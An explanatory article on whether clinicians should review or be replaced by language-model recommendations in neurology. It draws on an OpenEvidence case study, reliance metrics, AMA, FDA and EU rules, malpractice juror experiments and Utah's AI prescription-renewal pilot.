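# Clinicians and language-model recommendations: aid or replacement, and how far the outputs generalise across neurologic conditions and patients

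## What it means to keep a clinician in the loop

Clinicians ask for possible diagnoses, tests and treatments from large language models, which are programs that reply to text with text, and from products built on them. A clinician is "in the loop" when they see the model's recommendation and can accept, change or reject it before it affects the patient. People disagree about whether all, some or none of these recommendations need that check. Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely how often the model is wrong and how often a clinician catches the error without also rejecting good advice. Both are hard to establish in neurology, the medicine of the brain, spinal cord, nerves and muscles.

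### One patient, from history to decision

*One Hundred Cerebral Microhemorrhages* (Navarra, Petrella and colleagues, 2026) describes a 75-year-old man who saw specialists after two years of worry about his memory. He had two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and an earlier MRI had shown scattered microbleeds, which are tiny old leaks of blood in the brain. His diagnosis was mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves a person largely independent, and probable cerebral amyloid angiopathy, in which the protein amyloid collects in the walls of the brain's blood vessels and makes them prone to bleed.

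The patient's doctors treated him without AI. Afterwards, for *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*, Navarra, Ikramuddin and colleagues (2026) typed a summary of the case into OpenEvidence, a free product that answers US clinicians' questions from medical journals and guidelines. They compared its answers with the care he had received, and a stroke specialist from another institution checked the answers for mistakes. Nobody acted on the model's advice, so the case can show where errors arise but not what harm they would have caused.

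A clinician can be involved before the model is. Someone has to ask whether the man still manages his own money and pills, because that separates mild cognitive impairment from dementia. The summary left this out and gave no findings from a bedside neurological examination. OpenEvidence's list of next steps didn't include the question about money and pills either.

Clinicians can also contribute by choosing and interpreting tests. The number of microbleeds visible on MRI depends heavily on the sequence used. The patient's doctors ordered a sensitive sequence, while OpenEvidence advised establishing the number and location of the bleeds but did not name a sequence. It also treated an abnormal spinal-fluid ratio as proof of Alzheimer's disease, although amyloid angiopathy alone can raise that ratio, and it did not request the laboratory method used. The researchers had kept their prompts short,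 as a busy non-specialist might, and OpenEvidence seldom requested the missing information.

The model's text was right on the main points. After a follow-up question, it gave the same two diagnoses as the treating physician, suggested the same drug (donepezil), and advised against anti-amyloid antibodies, which are risky for someone with so many microbleeds. But it described a two-year decline as "subacute", which means developing over weeks or a few months, and it gave advice on preventing a second stroke to a man who had never had one. It also estimated his risk of a symptomatic brain haemorrhage at 5–7% a year, while the specialist's figure was about 1.2%. If the yearly risk stays constant, his five-year risk would be roughly 23–30% by the model's estimate and 6% by the specialist's.

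The clinician's decision is the last point at which an error can occur. OpenEvidence listed blood thinners as contraindicated, whereas specialists weigh the risks against the benefits. A doctor who trusted the answer because its diagnosis was right might withhold a useful drug. Another who noticed the "subacute" error might distrust the sound advice about antibodies. People who check the answers also make mistakes. The specialist reviewer faulted OpenEvidence for not mentioning a depression assessment, but the printed answer recommends the Geriatric Depression Scale.

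### How a model arrives at a recommendation

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of writing, and developers then train the model further to favour answers that people rate as useful. *Large language models for neurology* (Wunsch and Hier, 2026) describes how programs designed to predict the next token came to summarise clinical notes and reason through diagnoses as they grew larger. Many medical products add a search step, called retrieval, that finds relevant guidelines or papers and places passages from them in the prompt for the model to use and cite. This keeps answers current without retraining, though the model can still misread a passage or apply it to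 the wrong patient.

Older clinical software usually calculates a score with a fixed formula. The ABCD2 score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke soon after a transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode) by adding points for age, blood pressure, symptoms, duration and diabetes. The same inputs always give the same total, and a clinician can redo the sum by hand and see if a blood pressure reading is missing. A language model has no fixed list of inputs. It will produce a recommendation from whatever information it receives, and rewording the question may change the recommendation.

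Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, measured how much a prompt's wording can affect whether models make unsupported causal claims in business. Four models received statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. They avoided causal claims in 92–100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7–18% when prompted for practical recommendations. Okumura did not test clinical questions, but a clinician who asks "what should I do next?" is also requesting a practical recommendation.

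### Who acts, and what clinicians use now

Arrangements differ in who starts the exchange and in what happens if the clinician does nothing. OpenEvidence gives advice only when asked. A model could instead read every new chart and post notes, for example that an older patient's new headache calls for a blood test for inflamed arteries. The clinician can ignore the note, but did not have to think of asking. A model can also draft an order or letter that is sent only after the clinician signs it, although signing takes less effort than rewriting. Under later review, the model acts first, for example by renewing an epilepsy prescription, and a clinician checks all or a sample of its actions afterwards, so a mistake can reach the patient before anyone sees it. When a model acts alone, no clinician checks individual cases.

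Only answering, commenting and drafting keep a clinician in the loop as defined above. Later review is closer to an audit.

Most figures on current use concern answering questions and drafting text. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The survey's headline figure of 81% combines the 72% who used at least one AI tool with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

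OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of research published in JAMA in October 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the same research, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, where clinicians are least equipped to check the answers. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study examined use but not whether the answers were right or patients did better.

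Doximity, a US online network for physicians, surveyed 3,151 of its members in two rounds between March 2025 and January 2026. Among neurologists, 64% said they used AI in practice, the highest share of 15 specialties. Across all specialties, 37% used it at least daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that this share had passed half by November 2026 in a newer Doximity survey. Doximity's members may not resemble physicians in general, and "using AI" in these surveys includes dictating notes.

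### Following advice, and following it too far

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough independent checking. Okumura draws on Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed the bias to limited attention, with people most likely to skip the check when they have a lot else to think about. Okumura argues that language models may make this worse because they explain their advice fluently and sound equally confident on every subject.

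Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a clinician may also check wrong advice carefully and misjudge it. Agreement with the model does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because someone who approves every output of a fairly accurate model will usually be right without exercising any judgement.

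To separate judgement from compliance, an experimenter records the clinician's answer before and after the advice. That sorts the cases by who was right first:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clinician first right** | Both agree on the right answer | Keeping the answer is correct; switching is over-reliance. The retention rate comes from these cases |
| **Clinician first wrong** | Switching is correct; keeping the answer is under-reliance. The adoption rate comes from these cases | Neither rate counts these cases |

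Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two rates in 2023, under the names relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which in clinical terms come to this:

Adoption rate = cases where the clinician switches to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the model right

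Retention rate = cases where the clinician keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the model wrong

Suppose a neurologist and a model each judge the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60 and both wrong in 10; only the model is right in 20, and only the neurologist in 10. Alone, the neurologist gets 70 right and the model 80. The neurologist then sees the model's advice, switches to its correct answer in 12 of the 20 cases (an adoption rate of 60%) and keeps their own correct answer in 7 of the 10 (a retention rate of 70%). If nothing changes in the other cases, the neurologist now gets 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 right. Ideally, both rates would be 100%, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

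The neurologist got nine more cases right with the model's help, but the model alone would still have done slightly better, because the neurologist caught seven of its errors and rejected eight of its right answers. For review to beat the model alone, the errors caught have to outnumber the right answers rejected, and as the model improves, there are fewer errors to catch.

The rates exclude cases where the clinician and the model both start out wrong, though on the traditional view, accepting the model's wrong answer in those cases still counts as over-reliance (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). They also fit poorly with the many treatment decisions that have more than one acceptable answer. Clinicians at work rarely write down a first answer before they consult a model, so the rates come almost entirely from experiments. Of the 22 experiments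 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed across all fields, 20 used novices.

### Measuring how good the advice is

One of OpenEvidence's answers about the 75-year-old included accuracy figures for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking. It listed a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 70.8% for mild cognitive impairment. At those rates, the test would correctly flag about 84 of 100 people who have the impairment (sensitivity) and correctly clear about 71 of 100 who do not (specificity).

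A clinician looking at a positive result needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. This value depends on how common the condition is. Among 1,000 people of whom 200 have mild cognitive impairment, the same test would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 234, a positive predictive value of 42%. In a memory clinic where half the patients have it, the value rises to 74%.

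A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 patients a 5% yearly risk of haemorrhage, about five should bleed within the year. If only one does, the model is badly calibrated. The gap between OpenEvidence's 5–7% and the specialist's 1.2% suggests this kind of error, though one patient is not enough to establish it.

External validation means testing a system on patients from places or periods other than those used to build or tune it. For a stroke model tuned on one hospital's notes, testing on a second hospital's patients would count, but testing on other patients from the same hospital and period would not. Generalisability is the broader question of how far measured performance holds for other conditions, patients or hospitals. For instance, OpenEvidence closely matched the specialists on one man with amyloid angiopathy, but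 that is very little evidence of how it would handle a young woman with seizures.

### Why neurology is a demanding test

Much of a neurologic diagnosis rests on findings that a clinician must elicit by examining the patient. Someone has to strike the tendon to learn whether a reflex is brisk or absent, and a patch of numbness may go unnoticed until it is tested with a pin. Wunsch and Hier point out that a model can use only what someone has recorded, so a missed or badly described sign affects the output. Models that read scans directly depend less on written reports, but they do not examine the patient.

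The neurologist then has to work out where in the nervous system the damage lies. A weak leg can come from the brain, the spinal cord, a nerve root, a single nerve or the muscle itself. Brisk reflexes point towards the brain or cord, lost reflexes point towards a root or nerve, and loss of feeling below a certain level on the trunk suggests the cord. One wrong finding can lead the neurologist to look in the wrong part of the body. Wunsch and Hier describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4, now an old model, was asked to locate the lesion in 46 written stroke cases. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is 1 at best, was 0.85 for the region and 0.74 for the side. Most of its errors came from incomplete information or gaps in reasoning, and few from invented facts. The cases came from published reports, so clinicians had already found and written up the signs.

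If a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of the patients a model assesses, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, fewer than 2 in 100 of its positive flags will be correct. A clinician reviewing the flags will get used to dismissing them, including the occasional one that is right. Neurology has many diseases this rare, and for most of them a single hospital sees too few patients to measure a model's accuracy.

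## The case for the clinician deciding and the model advising

The main US doctors' organisations hold that a model may advise but a clinician must decide. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first policy on the subject in 2018. The AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because it believes these tools should enhance human intelligence and the patient-physician relationship rather than replace them.

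### What the professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution with the association's standing policies attached, states that "there generally should be a qualified human in the loop" for medical decisions, with few exceptions. The AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The physician must be able to override the output, and the AMA wants the physician to step in earlier in a patient's care as the possible harm grows.

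Read literally, this definition excludes much current use. A family doctor who asks OpenEvidence how to treat myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerve to muscle, is in the loop but may not be qualified in the AMA's sense. Clinicians often ask OpenEvidence questions like this from outside their own field.

The resolution was a response to events such as Utah's decision to let one company's AI renew prescriptions. It called for the AMA to draft model laws barring AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and to oppose independent licences for AI "providers". AMA delegates adopted a milder policy in June 2026. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the policy requires autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team, "be used at the direction of the treating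 physician" and have auditable data on safety and efficacy. The delegates also asked for a study of licensing.

Requiring a clinician to direct a tool is less strict than requiring them to approve each of its outputs. A neurologist could direct a tool to renew a stable patient's epilepsy drug every three months and never see a renewal. The AMA's press release, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, is stricter, saying AI should be an "assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The Texas Medical Association, which had pressed the AMA to act, also takes a stricter position. Philip Bernard, who chairs its committee on AI, wants "a physician who is actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making", according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

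Neurologists take much the same view. Wunsch and Hier report that the American Academy of Neurology, in its position statement, is hopeful about paperwork and efficiency but worried about safety, bias and reliability. Wunsch and Hier expect that by 2035 models may propose tests and challenge a neurologist's first idea, while the neurologist still makes the final decision.

Practical Neurology's *Medical-Legal Issues Related to the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) advises neurologists to treat a model's output as a starting point and never as the basis for an unchecked decision. It cites a 2025 study of 11 models in which 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations (confident but incorrect statements) came from faulty reasoning about cause or timing rather than missing medical knowledge. OpenEvidence's "subacute" error about the 75-year-old man was a timing error that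 a reader who did not know the history could easily have missed.

### Why the clinician should decide

One argument for leaving the decision to the clinician is that a model depends on what someone has recorded. For this reason, Wunsch and Hier conclude that no current AI can replace the neurologist's own examination. Models can also add errors to the record. Many clinicians now let AI write their visit notes, and Practical Neurology reports a warning from the American Academy of Neurology that these notes may include symptoms the patient never mentioned. If a second model then suggests a diagnosis from the note, only the people who were in the room can spot the invented symptom.

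This is a good reason for a clinician to collect and check the facts, but a weaker one for the clinician to weigh them afterwards.

Defenders also argue that someone must answer for each decision. A doctor can explain a choice to the patient's family, defend it in court and lose a licence over it, and a model can do none of these. But the responsible party need not be a doctor. Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. To show that the treating physician should be responsible, defenders must therefore also show that the physician has real control over the outcome.

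The choice also depends on the patient's aims and circumstances. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". Valproate, for example, controls some kinds of epilepsy well but can seriously harm a fetus. Whether a 25-year-old woman should take it depends on details that may be mostly missing from her chart: whether she might become pregnant, which alternatives she has tried, and what she could lose if she had another seizure, such as her driving licence or her job.

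But she could tell a model these things herself. Practical Neurology cites a 2025 study in which patients worried less about being judged by a chatbot than by a doctor. They preferred chatbots for sensitive topics but clinicians for diagnosis. Whyte states a principle but doesn't establish how often physicians ask about such matters in a short appointment.

The last argument is that some errors cannot be undone. Most strokes result from a clot that blocks an artery in the brain, but some result from bleeding, and the two can look alike at the bedside. Clot-dissolving drugs such as t-PA can restore blood flow when there is a clot but can make a bleed much worse, so doctors look for blood on a CT scan before giving one. A wrong sentence in a clinic letter can be corrected the next day, but the damage from a haemorrhage after t-PA may be permanent.

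Waiting for a clinician's approval also does permanent harm in stroke, because brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. A clinician's judgement is therefore least dependable in some of the decisions that most need it.

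### Malpractice law and the duty of care

In US malpractice law, and in many other common-law countries, a clinician's duty of care is non-delegable, so a doctor who passes a task to someone or something else still answers for the result. Practical Neurology concludes that liability does not move to the vendor when a neurologist acts on a model's wrong recommendation. The law is less settled when the user is a hospital or a clinician who is not a physician.

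Courts judge a doctor against the standard of care, which is what a reasonable and prudent neurologist would do in similar circumstances. The standard can change because it depends largely on what other neurologists do. If most of them start using a model to check for drug interactions, a neurologist who does not may fall below the standard. A neurologist who uses a model in a way most colleagues would consider careless may also fall below it.

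Some newer state laws also favor human review. In California, a clinic that sends a patient an AI-written clinical message must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified professional has reviewed the message first. Texas bars insurers from using AI to decide, even in part, that care is unnecessary or inappropriate.

### The FDA's independent-review test

The FDA regulates medical devices, and US law gives software developers a strong incentive to leave the decision to a clinician. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

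- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity).
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

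FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn complaints, including from the current chairman of the Senate health committee, that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute.

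The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state who should use the software and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The clinician can then judge whether the people in those data resemble the patient. For each patient, the output should show relevant unknowns, such as missing test results. OpenEvidence's answers about the 75-year-old man would have been easier to check if they had noted that a neurological examination was missing.

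Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA applies the same test to AI and to simpler software, which is whether the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation.

Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. Under the revised guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Urgency still counts against a product. Faruq and Deoras give several neurologic examples:

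| What the software does | FDA's approach |
| --- | --- |
| Recommends a treatment plan for a patient with diagnosed cognitive impairment, for a clinician to revise and finalise | No enforcement of device rules |
| Does the same but also analyses a PET brain scan | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses a radiologist's score of a head CT to indicate whether to start a stroke drug | Regulates it as a device |
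| Uses reported scan findings to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects a possible stroke from patient information and sounds an alarm | Regulates it as a device |

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, not whether clinicians review anything or could follow a language model's reasoning if they tried. Software that meets all four criteria can reach clinics without FDA review, so the clinician may be the first person outside the developer to test its advice. Practical Neurology notes that the general-purpose language models doctors consult are also outside FDA oversight. It reported in August 2026 that the FDA had cleared more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text.

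That month the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper sorts the devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the approach. Under this scheme, having a clinician involved lowers a product's risk but does not by itself determine how much scrutiny the product needs.

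### The European Union's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. The Act does not require a clinician to approve every recommendation, so a hospital could comply while using a system that acts without prior approval, if staff can monitor it and intervene.

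These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The 2024 Act placed medical devices in this second group.

### When a doctor overrules the AI and is wrong

All these rules assume that a clinician is free to disagree. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November that disagreeing with AI may make a doctor more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in NEJM AI in May 2025. The experiment involved radiologists and image-reading AI, not language models, but one of its two cases was neurologic.

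The design appears in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. One group of 652 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Another 682 read about a missed cancer, in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient or family suing:

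| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors sided against the radiologist slightly less often than with no AI, but that difference could have been chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think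 "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

The AI was right every time it disagreed with the radiologist, and no version included a doctor who followed an incorrect AI flag. Participants read a short vignette and did not hear from opposing lawyers and expert witnesses, as jurors would in a real trial. The percentages are therefore better evidence of a difference between the versions than of how often doctors would lose in court.

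### How the pressure could produce deference

Suppose an AI flags a lung scan that a radiologist thinks is normal. If the radiologist overrules the flag and is wrong, a jury may be harsher than it would have been without AI. Accepting a false flag leads to another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but is unlikely to end in a lawsuit. The radiologist is therefore legally safer accepting the flag, even against their own judgement. Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine".

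If clinicians deferred to the model, the retention rate would fall because they would abandon correct answers. They would still sign every decision, but their signatures would be little evidence of what they thought. In stroke, the harm could go beyond an unnecessary scan, since a false flag for bleeding might lead a doctor to withhold t-PA from a patient with a clot. However, the experiment measured jurors' opinions and did not test whether doctors change their behaviour in response to them.

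The pressure seems narrower for treatment advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented participants with a case in which a chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

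When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 US adults rated the doctor 5.45 on average for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to count as different. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern in the same experiment with 2,000 US adults. The newer study added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed expert witnesses. The physicians also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31) and made no clear distinction when the advice was unusual.

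A doctor who keeps to usual practice against an AI's unusual suggestion thus seems to run little extra risk. The doctor at risk is the one who departs from both usual practice and the AI's advice. Agreeing with the AI still gave some protection, since US adults rated each dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. The equivalence test could also have missed a small penalty for rejecting unusual advice.

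### What defenders propose

One remedy is to tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. In the brain-bleed case, this cut the share of jurors siding against the radiologist who had overruled the AI from 72.9% to 48.8%, but it made much less difference in the cancer case. This remedy also requires a known error rate, which a developer can get for software that flags bleeds by counting its false alarms. There is no single equivalent figure for a language model that answers any question.

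Another remedy is for the doctor to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. In the case, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged in a patient with a suspected stroke, and t-PA then made the bleeding worse. When the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI, 74.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 52.9% did when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

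The second reading takes time, which Bettelheim notes doctors may not have. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the extra reading protected the doctor but did not help the patient. A second reading might catch errors in practice, but this experiment could not show that. Practical Neurology's advice to record both the use of AI and the doctor's own reasoning in the notes has a similar limit, because it gives the doctor evidence of independent judgement whether or not that judgement was good.

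Doctors' groups also want to move liability to developers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that provider groups had asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these products. In November the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients and to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance. Under existing AMA policy, physicians should not be liable for a product's performance if they had no reason to doubt its quality, and an organisation that requires doctors to use an AI should be liable when that requirement prevents them from avoiding harm.

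Such a shield would help a doctor who reasonably followed bad advice, but it would do little for the radiologist in the mock trials, who caused harm by overruling an AI that was right. That radiologist would still have more to fear from disagreeing with the AI than from following it.

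## The case for letting models act without a clinician

Some physicians, researchers and developers argue that certain decisions would be better left to the model alone, citing both accuracy and access to care. A doctor's review delays care and adds cost, and a doctor who feels legally safer agreeing with the model will catch fewer of its mistakes.

The accuracy argument for letting a model act alone applies where the model is right more often than the clinician who would check it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, cites a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at tasks such as emergency triage. Even where a clinician's review catches more errors than it introduces, it is worthwhile only if that benefit outweighs the harm from the delay.

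Suppose a model recommends treatment for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 40 of them. Clinicians who review the recommendations correct 25 of those errors but also replace 10 right recommendations with wrong ones, which leaves 25 patients with wrong advice instead of 40. If the wait for review harms more than 15 other patients as badly as wrong advice would have, review does more harm than good. An hour's wait could cause that much harm in stroke, though a day's wait for an acne cream hardly ever would.

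The access argument applies even if the model is worse than a clinician. A woman with weekly migraines whose nearest neurologist is hours away and has no free appointment for months may be choosing between a model's advice and none. Advocates in Utah use figures for primary care. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions there, told the state in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) that all but five of its counties were short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. There are far fewer neurologists than family doctors, so the argument should be stronger for neurology.

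But the alternative to a model is often another doctor, even if not the ideal one. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal by AI and $39 for a video visit with one of its more than 100 physicians in Utah. A neurologic patient in a remote county may also need an examination more than advice, and neither a model nor a doctor on video can test reflexes.

### Replacing a task or replacing a profession

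Most advocates want to hand over particular tasks. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic, hopes AI will order tests and analyse results as well as renew prescriptions. Each doctor could then manage thousands more patients. Oskowitz would keep doctors, but a population would need fewer of them if he is right about how many patients each could manage.

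Luis Wenus, chief executive of Nolla Health, makes the access argument for one condition, acne. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), he says AI matters most when it helps people "get care they otherwise would not receive". His company hopes to handle routine cases so that dermatologists can see patients at risk of skin cancer.

Doctors without a stake in these companies tend to accept less autonomy. In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, Saag accepts autonomous refills and might add simple urinary infections, but thinks it "a stretch" to call AI ready to practise medicine across the board. Physician on FIRE, a website for doctors, defends refills, arguing that a human has already made the decision and the software only continues it unless the patient reports a problem. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary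 in JAMA Health Forum, calls the state's pilot "a measured step".

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, goes further with a template for bills to license AI medical services. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced such bills, many of them based on the template. Depending on its terms, a licence could cover much more than one task. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. He may be partly right, but this doesn't address their specific worries about missed side effects, and AI companies have money at stake too.

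None of these advocates proposes abolishing the medical profession. The closest position is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction a decade ago that AI would soon displace radiologists. Theo Zanos, who heads the health AI division at Northwell Health, rejected that idea at a Newsweek summit that Tanner reported on, saying that "today we are lacking radiologists more than ever". One failed forecast is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but it illustrates how software can take over part of a job without reducing demand for the people who do the rest.

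### What Doctronic may renew

Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

The list includes donepezil and memantine for Alzheimer's disease, pramipexole and ropinirole for Parkinson's disease, and rizatriptan and rimegepant for migraine. OpenEvidence suggested donepezil for the 75-year-old man with microbleeds. The list has no anti-seizure drugs, for which a wrong dose or a missed interaction can be especially dangerous.

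Under the agreement, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the patient in a national pharmacy database and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, as well as about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy if the answers fit the guidelines, and hands the case to a physician if they conflict or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it back to a physician.

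Human review then shrinks in three phases. A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two thresholds as applying separately to each group of medicines, which would mean considerably more review.

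Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct against these renewals, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. It also waived, for the AI, the requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record and give patients access to it, but patients kept their right to sue.

A state can't waive federal law, but the FDA has not intervened in the pilot so far. Perrone reported in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and had indicated it would take a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

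### The medical board's demand and the state's reply

The doctors and physician assistants on Utah's licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

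The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the Utah Division of Professional Licensing wrote with the AI office, pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The agencies also argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, since the pilot's purpose is to find out whether that approval can be dropped.

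The AI office made a better argument in its May memorandum, which compares Doctronic with how renewals usually happen. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Software that asks every patient about side effects may be an improvement on these practices.

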